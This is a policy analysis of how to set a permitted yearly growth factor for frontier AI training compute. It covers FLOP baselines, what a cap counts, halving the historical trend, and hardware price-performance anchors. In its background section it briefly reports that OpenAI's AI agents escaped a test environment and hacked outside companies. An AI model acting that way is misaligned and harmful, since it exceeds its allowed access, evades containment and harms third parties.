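# Ways to choose a permitted yearly growth factor for frontier AI training compute

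## What a cap on yearly compute growth fixes, and what an anchor is

A cap on compute growth is a proposed way to slow AI development. Developers train AI models on large clusters of specialised chips, and the largest training runs have lately grown four- to fivefold a year. Under a cap, a government or group of governments would let the largest run grow by no more than a fixed factor each year, for instance 1.5 or 2. The choice of factor matters a good deal because its effect compounds every year.

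The question became practical in the summer of 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures by the day of publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, according to the text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma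 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and signed the letter, made his own call in September. The letter does not specify what pace would be slow enough or what units to measure it in.

### Training compute and its units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. This count is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week,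 it performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One A100 running at full speed would take around 50,000 years to do that much computation. Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost about $490 million and used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Numbers this large are easier to compare by their exponents. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase, so going from 10^25 to 10^27 is an increase of two OOM. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, took about 1.8×10^19 operations, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1×10^25, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (the Italian version of a New York Times article). That is an increase of a little over six OOM in five years.

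Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but doing so triggers duties such as notifying the authorities and testing the model. A growth cap would forbid training runs above its limit, and the limit would change every year.

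Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can verify it without learning trade secrets. But they call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses, and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. A cap relies on compute more heavily than an initial filter does.

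### The growth rule

The rule itself is short:

C(t) = C0 × g^t

Here C(t) is the largest permitted training run t years after the cap starts, C0 is the baseline (the run size, on a stated date, from which permitted growth is counted) and g is the yearly growth factor. With g = 2, the permitted run is twice the baseline after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. A law or treaty that sets such a cap has to specify the baseline, the growth factor and the quantity that both refer to.

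Writers express compute growth as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or as a doubling time. The OOM a year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor, and the doubling time in years is 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by the OOM a year. The table converts between the three for five yearly factors. Its last column starts from a baseline of 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Growth factor (g) | OOM a year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Largest permitted run after five years |
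|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 0.1 | 3 years | 10 years | 1.6×10^27 FLOP |
| 1.58 | 0.2 | 18 months | 5 years | 5×10^27 FLOP |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12 months | 3.3 years | 1.6×10^28 FLOP |
| 4.5 | 0.65 | 5.5 months | 1.5 years | 9×10^29 FLOP |
| 10 | 1 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 5×10^31 FLOP |

Small differences between yearly growth factors compound quickly. A factor of 2 permits runs about a quarter larger than a factor of 1.58 does after one year, about three times as large after five, and more than ten times as large after ten. Such comparisons are easier in OOM a year, because logarithms add where factors multiply. For example, growth of 0.2 OOM a year for ten years comes to two OOM.

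### The baseline

The worked examples from here on start from 5×10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. This is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it in September 2025 as the largest run to date. The examples use the later date for convenience, and the estimate is probably too low for the end of 2026. Bhatia puts the training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, at almost 10^27 operations, about twice the starting figure used here.

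The little public information about the hardware is consistent with that higher figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* model reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training). If 10^27 FLOP is split evenly among 100,000 chips, each has to perform 10^22. A chip that averages 10^15 operations a second, roughly three times the A100's top speed, would take just under four months to do that.

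Other evidence points to smaller runs. In his essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) highlighted this statement in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, which seems right. Still, some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier.

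Outsiders' estimates are rough because the companies do not publish the details. Epoch AI used Anthropic's hints about cost to estimate that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". A regulator that could demand the companies' records would have little or no such uncertainty.

An error in the baseline multiplies every later limit by the same amount. If the right baseline is 10^27, every permitted run in the table doubles, whatever the growth factor g. The stricter the cap, the more years of growth a given error represents. A doubling takes 18 months at a factor of 1.58 a year, but only five and a half months at 4.5. At 1.58, the gap between 10^26 and 10^27 amounts to five years.

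The baseline also helps determine whether the cap is binding at the start, meaning that it is set below what developers would otherwise do. Suppose a developer whose largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP plans to grow 4.5-fold a year, under a cap that starts at 5×10^26 FLOP and doubles annually. The developer's planned run would not reach the cap until two years later, when both would be about 2×10^27 FLOP, even though the cap's growth factor is less than half the developer's. A competitor already at 5×10^26 FLOP with the same planned growth would be constrained in the first year.

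### What the cap counts

The formula works for any countable quantity. The most obvious one is the compute used in a single training run, but even a single run has to be defined by which stages count. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then refine it in further rounds (post-training). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, one of the later stages, usually added around 1% to the compute and hardly ever more than about 14%. The recitals of the EU's AI Act instead add the stages together.

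The difference may be small for a reporting line, but it could be large for a cap. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At a growth factor of 1.58, that equals three and a half to six and a half years of permitted growth. A cap on pre-training alone would not stop a developer who found new enhancements of that size from making the equivalent gains. The 1% figure is also unlikely to hold. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training.

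The same analysis shows that a cap on single training runs can miss growth in the total compute used to develop a model. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

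Several proposals from 2026 close that gap by counting everything a developer does with its chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and sort it by purpose. Sorting is the hard part, and Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than miss a relevant one.

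These proposals, however, limit shares of compute rather than its growth. If a company's total compute triples in a year, so does the compute in the 5% share that the AI Futures Project's numbers leave for building stronger models. To limit growth as well, a regulator would have to apply the formula to the total or to the part used to build stronger models.

The remaining candidate is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. If better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was at the reference date, a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

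A cap's effect depends heavily on whether it limits plain or effective compute. Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A cap that lets plain training compute grow by a factor of 1.58 a year lets effective compute grow by a factor of about 4.7. If the cap applies the same 1.58 to effective compute instead, the plain compute of the largest permitted run has to shrink by almost half each year. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than training compute, but much harder to measure, which is a serious drawback in a rule that has to be enforced.

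A plain cap does not directly limit the share of AI progress that comes from better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60% to 80% for that share. A cap could still slow this progress, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, but it would have to cover a developer's total compute and not just single runs. The worked examples below count a single run in plain FLOP, which is the easiest version to calculate and also the easiest to get around.

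### Anchors

The growth factor still has to be chosen. An anchor is a fact or forecast from which someone derives that factor by a stated rule. For example, computer chips improve every year, but that fact alone implies nothing about how much growth a government should permit. Adding the rule that developers may spend no more than they do now gives a growth factor. Critics can then say whether they dispute the fact or the rule, though the rule is often more contestable.

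Four anchors come up in what follows:

- A fraction of the historical trend. Measure how fast the largest runs have grown in the past, and permit some stated part of that growth.
- Hardware gains at constant spending. Measure how fast price-performance improves, meaning the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and let runs grow only as fast as a fixed budget allows.
- A target date for a given scale. Pick a size of run that seems to call for special caution, decide how early anyone may reach it, and solve the formula for g.
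- The pace of safety research. Forecast how long researchers need to learn to control models of the next size up, and set the factor so that they have that long.

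## A fraction of the historical growth trend

Researchers usually estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If a regulator permits half of that trend, taken at its midpoint of 4.5, the growth factor is about 2.1, or a doubling every 11 months. This figure depends on which models and years the trend includes, and on what the regulator halves.

### Where the four-to-fivefold figure comes from

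Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI calculated the figure in 2024 from compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if it is often cited, set a record on a well-known benchmark, is historically important, or has many users. Sevilla and Roldán plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the growth in OOM a year. To gauge the uncertainty, they refitted the line to many random samples of the data. They found that compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. The interval reflects how much the slope depends on which models are in the data, but it does not cover errors that many of the compute estimates share.

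A cap would limit only the largest runs, so growth among those is more relevant. Training compute for models that were among the ten largest when they came out grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period. But a line with a bend around 2018 fits these models much better than a single straight line, and after the bend growth slows to a factor of 4.2 a year (3.6 to 4.9). This estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3.

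Growth estimates for language models are higher. Training compute for all notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, which Sevilla and Roldán attribute to the field starting small and catching up with the rest of AI. Among the ten largest language models, compute has grown about 5.0-fold a year since mid-2020, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. "Four to five" is a sensible summary of all these results, but it reflects a judgement about which results to trust rather than the output of any one fit.

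Sevilla and Roldán also checked the range against known models. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP. Growth by a factor of 4 a year predicts a largest run of 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and a factor of 5 predicts 3×10^25. Their estimate for GPT-4 was 2×10^25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 was in the data that produced the growth rate. With only the data from before GPT-3, they would have found yearly factors of 3.2 for notable models and 6.9 for the largest ones. Those rates predict between about 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, nearly a ninefold range over less than three years.

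Epoch AI's newest estimate is slightly higher. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, training compute for language models among the five largest of their time has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

The most recent record runs fall below that line. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 in mid-2025 would have produced a run of 2.5×10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, but Bhatia estimates that GPT-6 Astra used just under 10^27. The record grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and somewhat under 4 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are rough, and two models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they are a reason to prefer the lower half of Epoch AI's interval.

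### What "half the trend" means

Suppose negotiators agree to permit half of a 4.5-fold trend. They might still disagree about what they had agreed to.

| Reading | Calculation | Growth factor (g) | Total growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the factor | 4.5 ÷ 2 | 2.25 | about 3,300 times |
| Half the logarithmic rate | √4.5 | 2.12 | about 1,800 times |
| Half the yearly increase | 1 + 3.5 ÷ 2 | 2.75 | about 25,000 times |
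| No cap, trend continues | | 4.5 | about 3.4 million times |

Most people might halve the trend by halving its yearly percentage increase. A growth factor of 4.5 is an increase of 350% a year, and half of that is 175%, which is a growth factor of 2.75. Over ten years, this method permits more than 13 times as much growth as halving the logarithmic rate.

Only the logarithmic reading is coherent, because it gives the same answer whatever period the regulator uses. A growth factor of 4.5 a year equals 1.134 a month. Halving the monthly factor gives 0.567, so the largest permitted run would shrink by more than 40% every month. Halving the monthly increase gives a factor of 1.067, which compounds to 2.17 over a year rather than the 2.75 in the table. Halving the logarithmic rate gives a factor of 1.065 a month, which compounds to 2.12 over a year, the same as the yearly calculation.

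The logarithmic reading also has a simple meaning: everything takes twice as long. The doubling time goes from 5.5 months to 11, and a size that developers would have reached in three years becomes legal after six. For any other fraction f of a historical factor G, the formula is

g = G^f

A quarter of a 4.5-fold trend is then 1.46 a year, and three quarters is 3.09.

The coherent way to halve a growth trend is to take the square root of its yearly factor. Halving the factor itself gives a similar result only when the trend happens to be near 4, and the two methods agree exactly at 4, where both give 2. If the trend were 1.5, halving the factor would give 0.75, so a rule meant to permit slower growth would force the largest runs to shrink by a quarter every year. A treaty could avoid this problem by stating the permitted factor or doubling time instead of "half the trend".

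### How far the choice of years moves the result

The historical growth rate depends heavily on the period measured. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010, a factor of 1.5 a year. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a factor of about 11.5 a year.

Sevilla and Roldán tentatively explain why growth that fast did not last. In the early 2010s, experiments were small compared with existing hardware, so developers could increase training compute quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrive. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, also falls near the end of OpenAI's period and steepens any trend line that passes through it.

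The next table applies half the logarithmic rate to these estimates. The last column starts from 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Models and period | Yearly growth | Half the trend (g) | Largest permitted run after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before 2010 | 1.5 | 1.23 | 1.4×10^27 FLOP |
| Large-scale models, 2016 to 2022 | 2.3 | 1.52 | 4×10^27 FLOP |
| Ten largest, 2018 to 2024, with AlphaGo | 3.3 | 1.82 | 1×10^28 FLOP |
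| Ten largest, 2018 to 2024, without AlphaGo | 4.2 | 2.05 | 1.8×10^28 FLOP |
| Five largest language models since 2020 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.8×10^28 FLOP |
| Largest models, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2×10^29 FLOP |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's earlier work. In 2022 its researchers defined large-scale models as those well above the average size of their time, and found that their training compute grew by a factor of only 2.3 a year (1.6 to 3.0). They later dropped that definition because it was sensitive to outliers and included models trained with little compute.

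In the past, a cap set at a fraction of the historical trend could have been far too loose or far too tight, even though careful people had estimated the trend from the best data they had. Half of OpenAI's 2018 trend is a growth factor of 3.4 a year. The largest runs then grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so a cap meant to halve growth would have allowed 85% of it on a logarithmic scale. Half of the 2022 estimate for large-scale models is a factor of 1.52, which on the same scale is only about a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI now reports.

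For a cap that starts now, the best choice is probably the trend since 2020 among the largest language models, because the cap would limit their training runs. Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 for that trend gives a growth factor between 2.0 and 2.45. The small difference between these factors compounds, so over ten years the lower one permits about 1,000-fold growth and the higher one almost 8,000-fold.

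### What the growth consists of

One useful way to split the trend is into dollars spent and operations per dollar, which multiply to give compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. That cost covers energy and the share of the hardware's value that a run uses up. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

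Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. A 3.5-fold growth in spending accounts for about 78% of fivefold compute growth, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, also mostly because developers spent more. Taking a fraction of the historical trend therefore largely means taking a fraction of the growth in AI companies' budgets.

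The other split is by the physical factors that determine a run's compute, which are the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. For models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of runs by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, faster chips for a quarter and longer runs for a third. Developers also seem to have got slightly better at keeping their chips busy, but only 22 models had data on this and Epoch AI left it out.

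Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which covers the period since 2020, also attributes one third of compute growth to longer runs, but this doesn't match its other numbers. Compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year and run length by a factor of about 1.4, so longer runs account for only 21% of the growth on a log scale. To account for a third, run length would have had to grow by a factor of 1.69 a year.

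The remaining figures are also inconsistent. Epoch AI gives growth of about 2.4 a year for the computing power behind the largest runs. Multiplying that by 1.4 for longer runs gives 3.4, well short of 4.8. Missing data may explain part of the gap, since only 19 of the 42 models in the compute trend had a known duration. For those 19, Epoch AI also calculated how much compute each model would have used if its hardware had run for exactly a year, and found growth of 3.2. The ratio of 4.8 to 3.2 implies that longer runs contributed a factor of 1.5, or 26% of the total.

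The "one third" figure probably comes from the older analysis, where it was correct. For the period since 2020, a fifth to a quarter seems a better estimate. Once runs stop getting longer, the yearly growth factor would fall from 4.8 to 3.4 if longer runs had supplied a fifth of the growth, or to about 2.8 if they had supplied a third.

### What past growth has to do with safety

The main weakness of this anchor is that nobody chose the past growth rate based on whether researchers could keep the resulting models under control. It resulted from competition between developers, how much investors would pay and how many chips the industry could make. If growth of 4.5 a year is far too fast for safety research, 2.1 may be too fast as well, and if 4.5 is safe, there is no reason to lower it to 2.1. A better measurement of the trend would not fix this.

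A defender could reply that halving growth at least gains a predictable amount of time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which that is true, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. It is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months.

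In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better methods come from experiments that themselves need compute. When compute for experiments grows more slowly, so do the gains from better methods, after a short delay. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

with both growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and λ/β how strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute for experiments. All of these are constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under a growth factor of 2.12 instead of 4.5, the doubling time would go from seven months to 14. Under the 2.75 that comes from halving the yearly increase, it would be only about ten.

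The evidence for the model is decent but thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models built with the same methods within each family but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the high end. They do not consider the test decisive.

The bigger assumption is that compute, rather than research labour, limits the discovery of better methods. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. When Whitfill and colleagues do so, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress may keep speeding up without much larger training runs as AI takes on more of the work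 on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that case, halving compute growth would delay progress less than the model implies. The model also covers all the compute that a developer uses for research and training, so its prediction does not apply to a cap on single runs.

The anchor's main strength is that it makes negotiation easier. Anyone can look up the trend, and a government that finds half too strict can propose two thirds without needing a new theory of AI risk. The Kyoto Protocol similarly set targets as percentages of 1990 emissions. However, the parties may argue over the reference period instead, and the table above includes several they could choose from.

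A treaty would also have to fix that period permanently. Suppose it defined the permitted factor as half the trend of the previous five years and updated it every five years. The first limit would be 2.12. If developers then increased training compute as fast as the cap allowed, the measured trend five years later would be 2.12, and the new limit would be 1.46. After another five years it would be 1.21. Some people might welcome a cap that tightens like this, but the tightening should be a deliberate choice.

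### Whether the trend itself is right

All of these estimates come from outsiders and may be too high. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models of 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic's statement, as backslashN quotes it, adds that many of the models used "considerably less", and the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

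Replying to backslashN, the forecaster Nesov lowered his estimate for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models from 3×10^26 FLOP to about a quarter of that. Half as many chips would explain only part of the reduction. The rest comes from assuming that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which older chips process about twice as fast. A FLOP count treats both formats the same, so switching to shorter numbers can look like growth in compute even if the hardware and the length of the run have not changed. A cap on compute growth would need a rule for such switches.

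Overestimates of training compute make the trend too steep only if the error has grown over time. If outsiders had overestimated every model since 2020 by the same factor, the slope would be right and only the baseline would need correcting. A growing error is plausible because companies have published less over time. Suppose the estimates were accurate in 2020 and the overestimate then rose steadily to fourfold over six years. True growth would be about 4x a year instead of 5x, and half the trend would be 2.0x instead of 2.24x. Over ten years, the mistaken cap would permit about three times as much growth as the correct one.

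It is unclear how much of this applies beyond Anthropic. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, estimates for the other companies may be about right. Some Claude models would then drop out of the five largest, and the trend among the rest might hardly change.

Estimates may also understate the growth trend. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also use substantial compute to generate synthetic training data, train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones and improve reasoning in post-training. The usual ways of counting often miss this compute, which makes estimates too low for recent models and the trend look too flat. Without the companies' records, nobody can say which error is larger.

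### Whether half the trend would slow anything down

A cap at half the trend would probably bind in the near term. Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next large model to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the model will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If the cap started at 5×10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and grew by a factor of 2.12 a year, that run would not be legal until the middle of 2028.

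Later years are less certain, because in several forecasts growth slows even without a cap. In its median scenario, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 4.6-fold yearly growth until 2030, by which time the largest training cluster would cost $200 billion. After that, shortages of power and chips limit investment growth to 20% a year. With an assumed 1.3-fold yearly gain in hardware price-performance, compute would then grow only about 1.6-fold a year if runs stop getting longer, well below the 2.12-fold growth that half the trend would permit.

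In that scenario, the cap would still bind until roughly 2040, because by the end of 2030 the uncapped run would use about 22 times as much compute as the permitted one. If the slowdown comes early, as in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, the cap could become irrelevant within a few years. Investment in the largest cluster would level off at $30 billion because AI progress disappoints, and training compute would then grow only slightly faster than hardware improves.

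Chip supply suggests a slowdown of intermediate size. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The leading developers can increase their training compute faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the total, of which they probably used less than half at Epoch AI's last count. They can also train for longer, though Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach a full year around March 2029 and considers much longer ones unlikely. Once both options run out, growth in training compute would settle near a factor of 2.5 a year unless chip production speeds up. A cap of 2.12 would then permit 82% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

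OpenAI's own plans also imply slower growth. Whitfill and colleagues used the company's projected spending on compute through 2030 to project that its compute would grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In their model, this slowdown delays AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays agents that complete such tasks 80% of the time by seven years. These delays don't require a cap, so a government that credited them to its policy would overstate the policy's benefit.

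Negotiators could respond by taking a fraction of expected growth instead of past growth. For example, half of the expected 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip supply, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of 1.58 a year. But they would then have to agree on a forecast, which is harder than agreeing on a published trend, and the anchor would lose much of its appeal.

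## Hardware gains at constant spending

Negotiators could let training compute grow only as fast as a fixed budget buys more of it, rather than basing the limit on past trends or forecasts of chip supply. Price-performance has improved by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 a year, depending on the measure. On a logarithmic scale, that is between a sixth and a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute for the largest language models, so this limit would be much stricter than half the trend.

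### From a budget to a growth factor

Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × duration × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach on average during the run.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) used this formula to estimate how large a run the US government could pay for. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 provides 2.2×10^10 operations a second per dollar, that a run lasts 100 days and that utilization is 40%. On those assumptions, a billion dollars of hardware performs about 7.6×10^25 FLOP in one run. The baseline run of 5×10^26 FLOP would need about $6.6 billion of hardware, or about 145,000 H100s.

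If spending, duration and utilization stay the same from year to year, the growth factor equals the yearly gain in price-performance. When a dollar buys 1.35 times as much speed as a year ago, the largest permitted run is 1.35 times as large.

The anchor holds utilization, run length and spending fixed, but the first two could not grow for long anyway. A developer at 40% utilization can gain at most another factor of 2.5, and runs cannot keep getting longer as they have since 2018. The anchor therefore mainly restrains spending, which has driven most of the growth in compute.

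The best reason for the rule is that it keeps the cost of the largest run constant, so roughly the same number of organisations can afford one each year. But like the historical trend, hardware progress has nothing to do with safety, and a model that costs the same to train as last year's may still be more dangerous.

### Measured gains

In 2022, Epoch AI compared the prices and speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, growing by a factor of 1.33 a year. The yearly factor was 1.40 for GPUs that researchers had used for well-known machine learning models, and 1.26 for the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month.

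Epoch AI suspected that the factor of 1.40 partly reflected labs choosing better GPUs rather than GPUs improving, and the difference from the overall trend was not statistically significant. It settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered a doubling time below two years, equivalent to a yearly factor above 1.41, implausible.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is above that limit. Using sales and prices for 24 chips, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The older study counted every GPU model once, while the new one gives more weight to chips that sell more, so its measure rises when buyers move from an old chip to a better one, even if neither chip has changed. That suits this anchor, since developers buy the chips that are available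 in quantity.

A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100, from 2016, which is a factor of 1.49 a year over nine years. Comparing only the first and last quarters of Epoch AI's new series gives about 1.40 a year. This differs from the fitted trend because the trend also depends on the quarters in between.

| What the study measured | Growth factor (g) | Largest permitted run after five years |
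|---|---|---|
| Best GPU of each month, 2006 to 2021 | 1.26 | 1.6×10^27 FLOP |
| All GPUs, 32-bit numbers, 2006 to 2021 | 1.33 | 2.0×10^27 FLOP |
| All GPUs with 16-bit data, 2006 to 2021 | 1.35 | 2.3×10^27 FLOP |
| GPUs used in machine learning, 2006 to 2021 | 1.40 | 2.7×10^27 FLOP |
| Average dollar spent on AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 | 3.7×10^27 FLOP |

These permitted runs differ by a little more than a factor of two, far less than under the different readings of the historical trend. Yearly gains varied widely around the average. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. A cap that followed each year's measured gain would have permitted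 growth factors of 1.23 and then 1.91. A fixed factor based on a long average avoids these jumps, but the cost of the largest run then varies from year to year.

The type of chip matters even more than the year. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought 2.3 times as much performance when spent on the GB300 as on the H100, and 5.9 times as much when spent on Google's TPU v6e. Part of the TPU's advantage arises because Epoch AI values TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

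A frozen budget would favour companies that design their own chips. It would also make the cap depend on Nvidia's pricing. If Nvidia cut its margin, price-performance would jump and the permitted training run would grow, even if the chips hadn't improved.

### Shorter numbers

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double a run's FLOP count on the same hardware. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less circuitry, and the chip has to move half as much data. Berg and Ho include this doubling in their estimate.

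Most measures of hardware gains leave out the gain from switching to lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI's 2022 study compared speeds within a single format and found similar rates of improvement for 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout so that old and new chips are comparable. Epoch AI's latest measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation.

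Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of machine learning chips grew by 36% a year, and that new number formats and specialised circuits added substantial further gains. These gains are per chip, not per dollar, so they do not translate directly into a growth factor. But they show that a study limited to one format misses some of the gains available to developers.

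Estimates of price-performance growth can differ widely between number formats. Epoch AI cites a 2019 study by Bergal, which found that price-performance grew by a factor of 1.17 a year for 32-bit operations and 1.47 a year for a 16-bit operation that combines multiplication and addition. Epoch AI distrusted the higher figure because it was based on only nine data points.

Suppose developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over three years, which doubles the operations they get for the same spending. This multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.26, raising it from 1.49 to 1.88. The gain is temporary because numbers can only be shortened so far. Going from 16 bits to 4 would give about a factor of four in total. If a treaty fixed the permitted factor at 1.88 permanently, developers could start increasing their budgets again once the switch was complete. Weighting operations by their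 number of bits would avoid this, and the permitted factor would stay at 1.49.

### What "constant spending" leaves open

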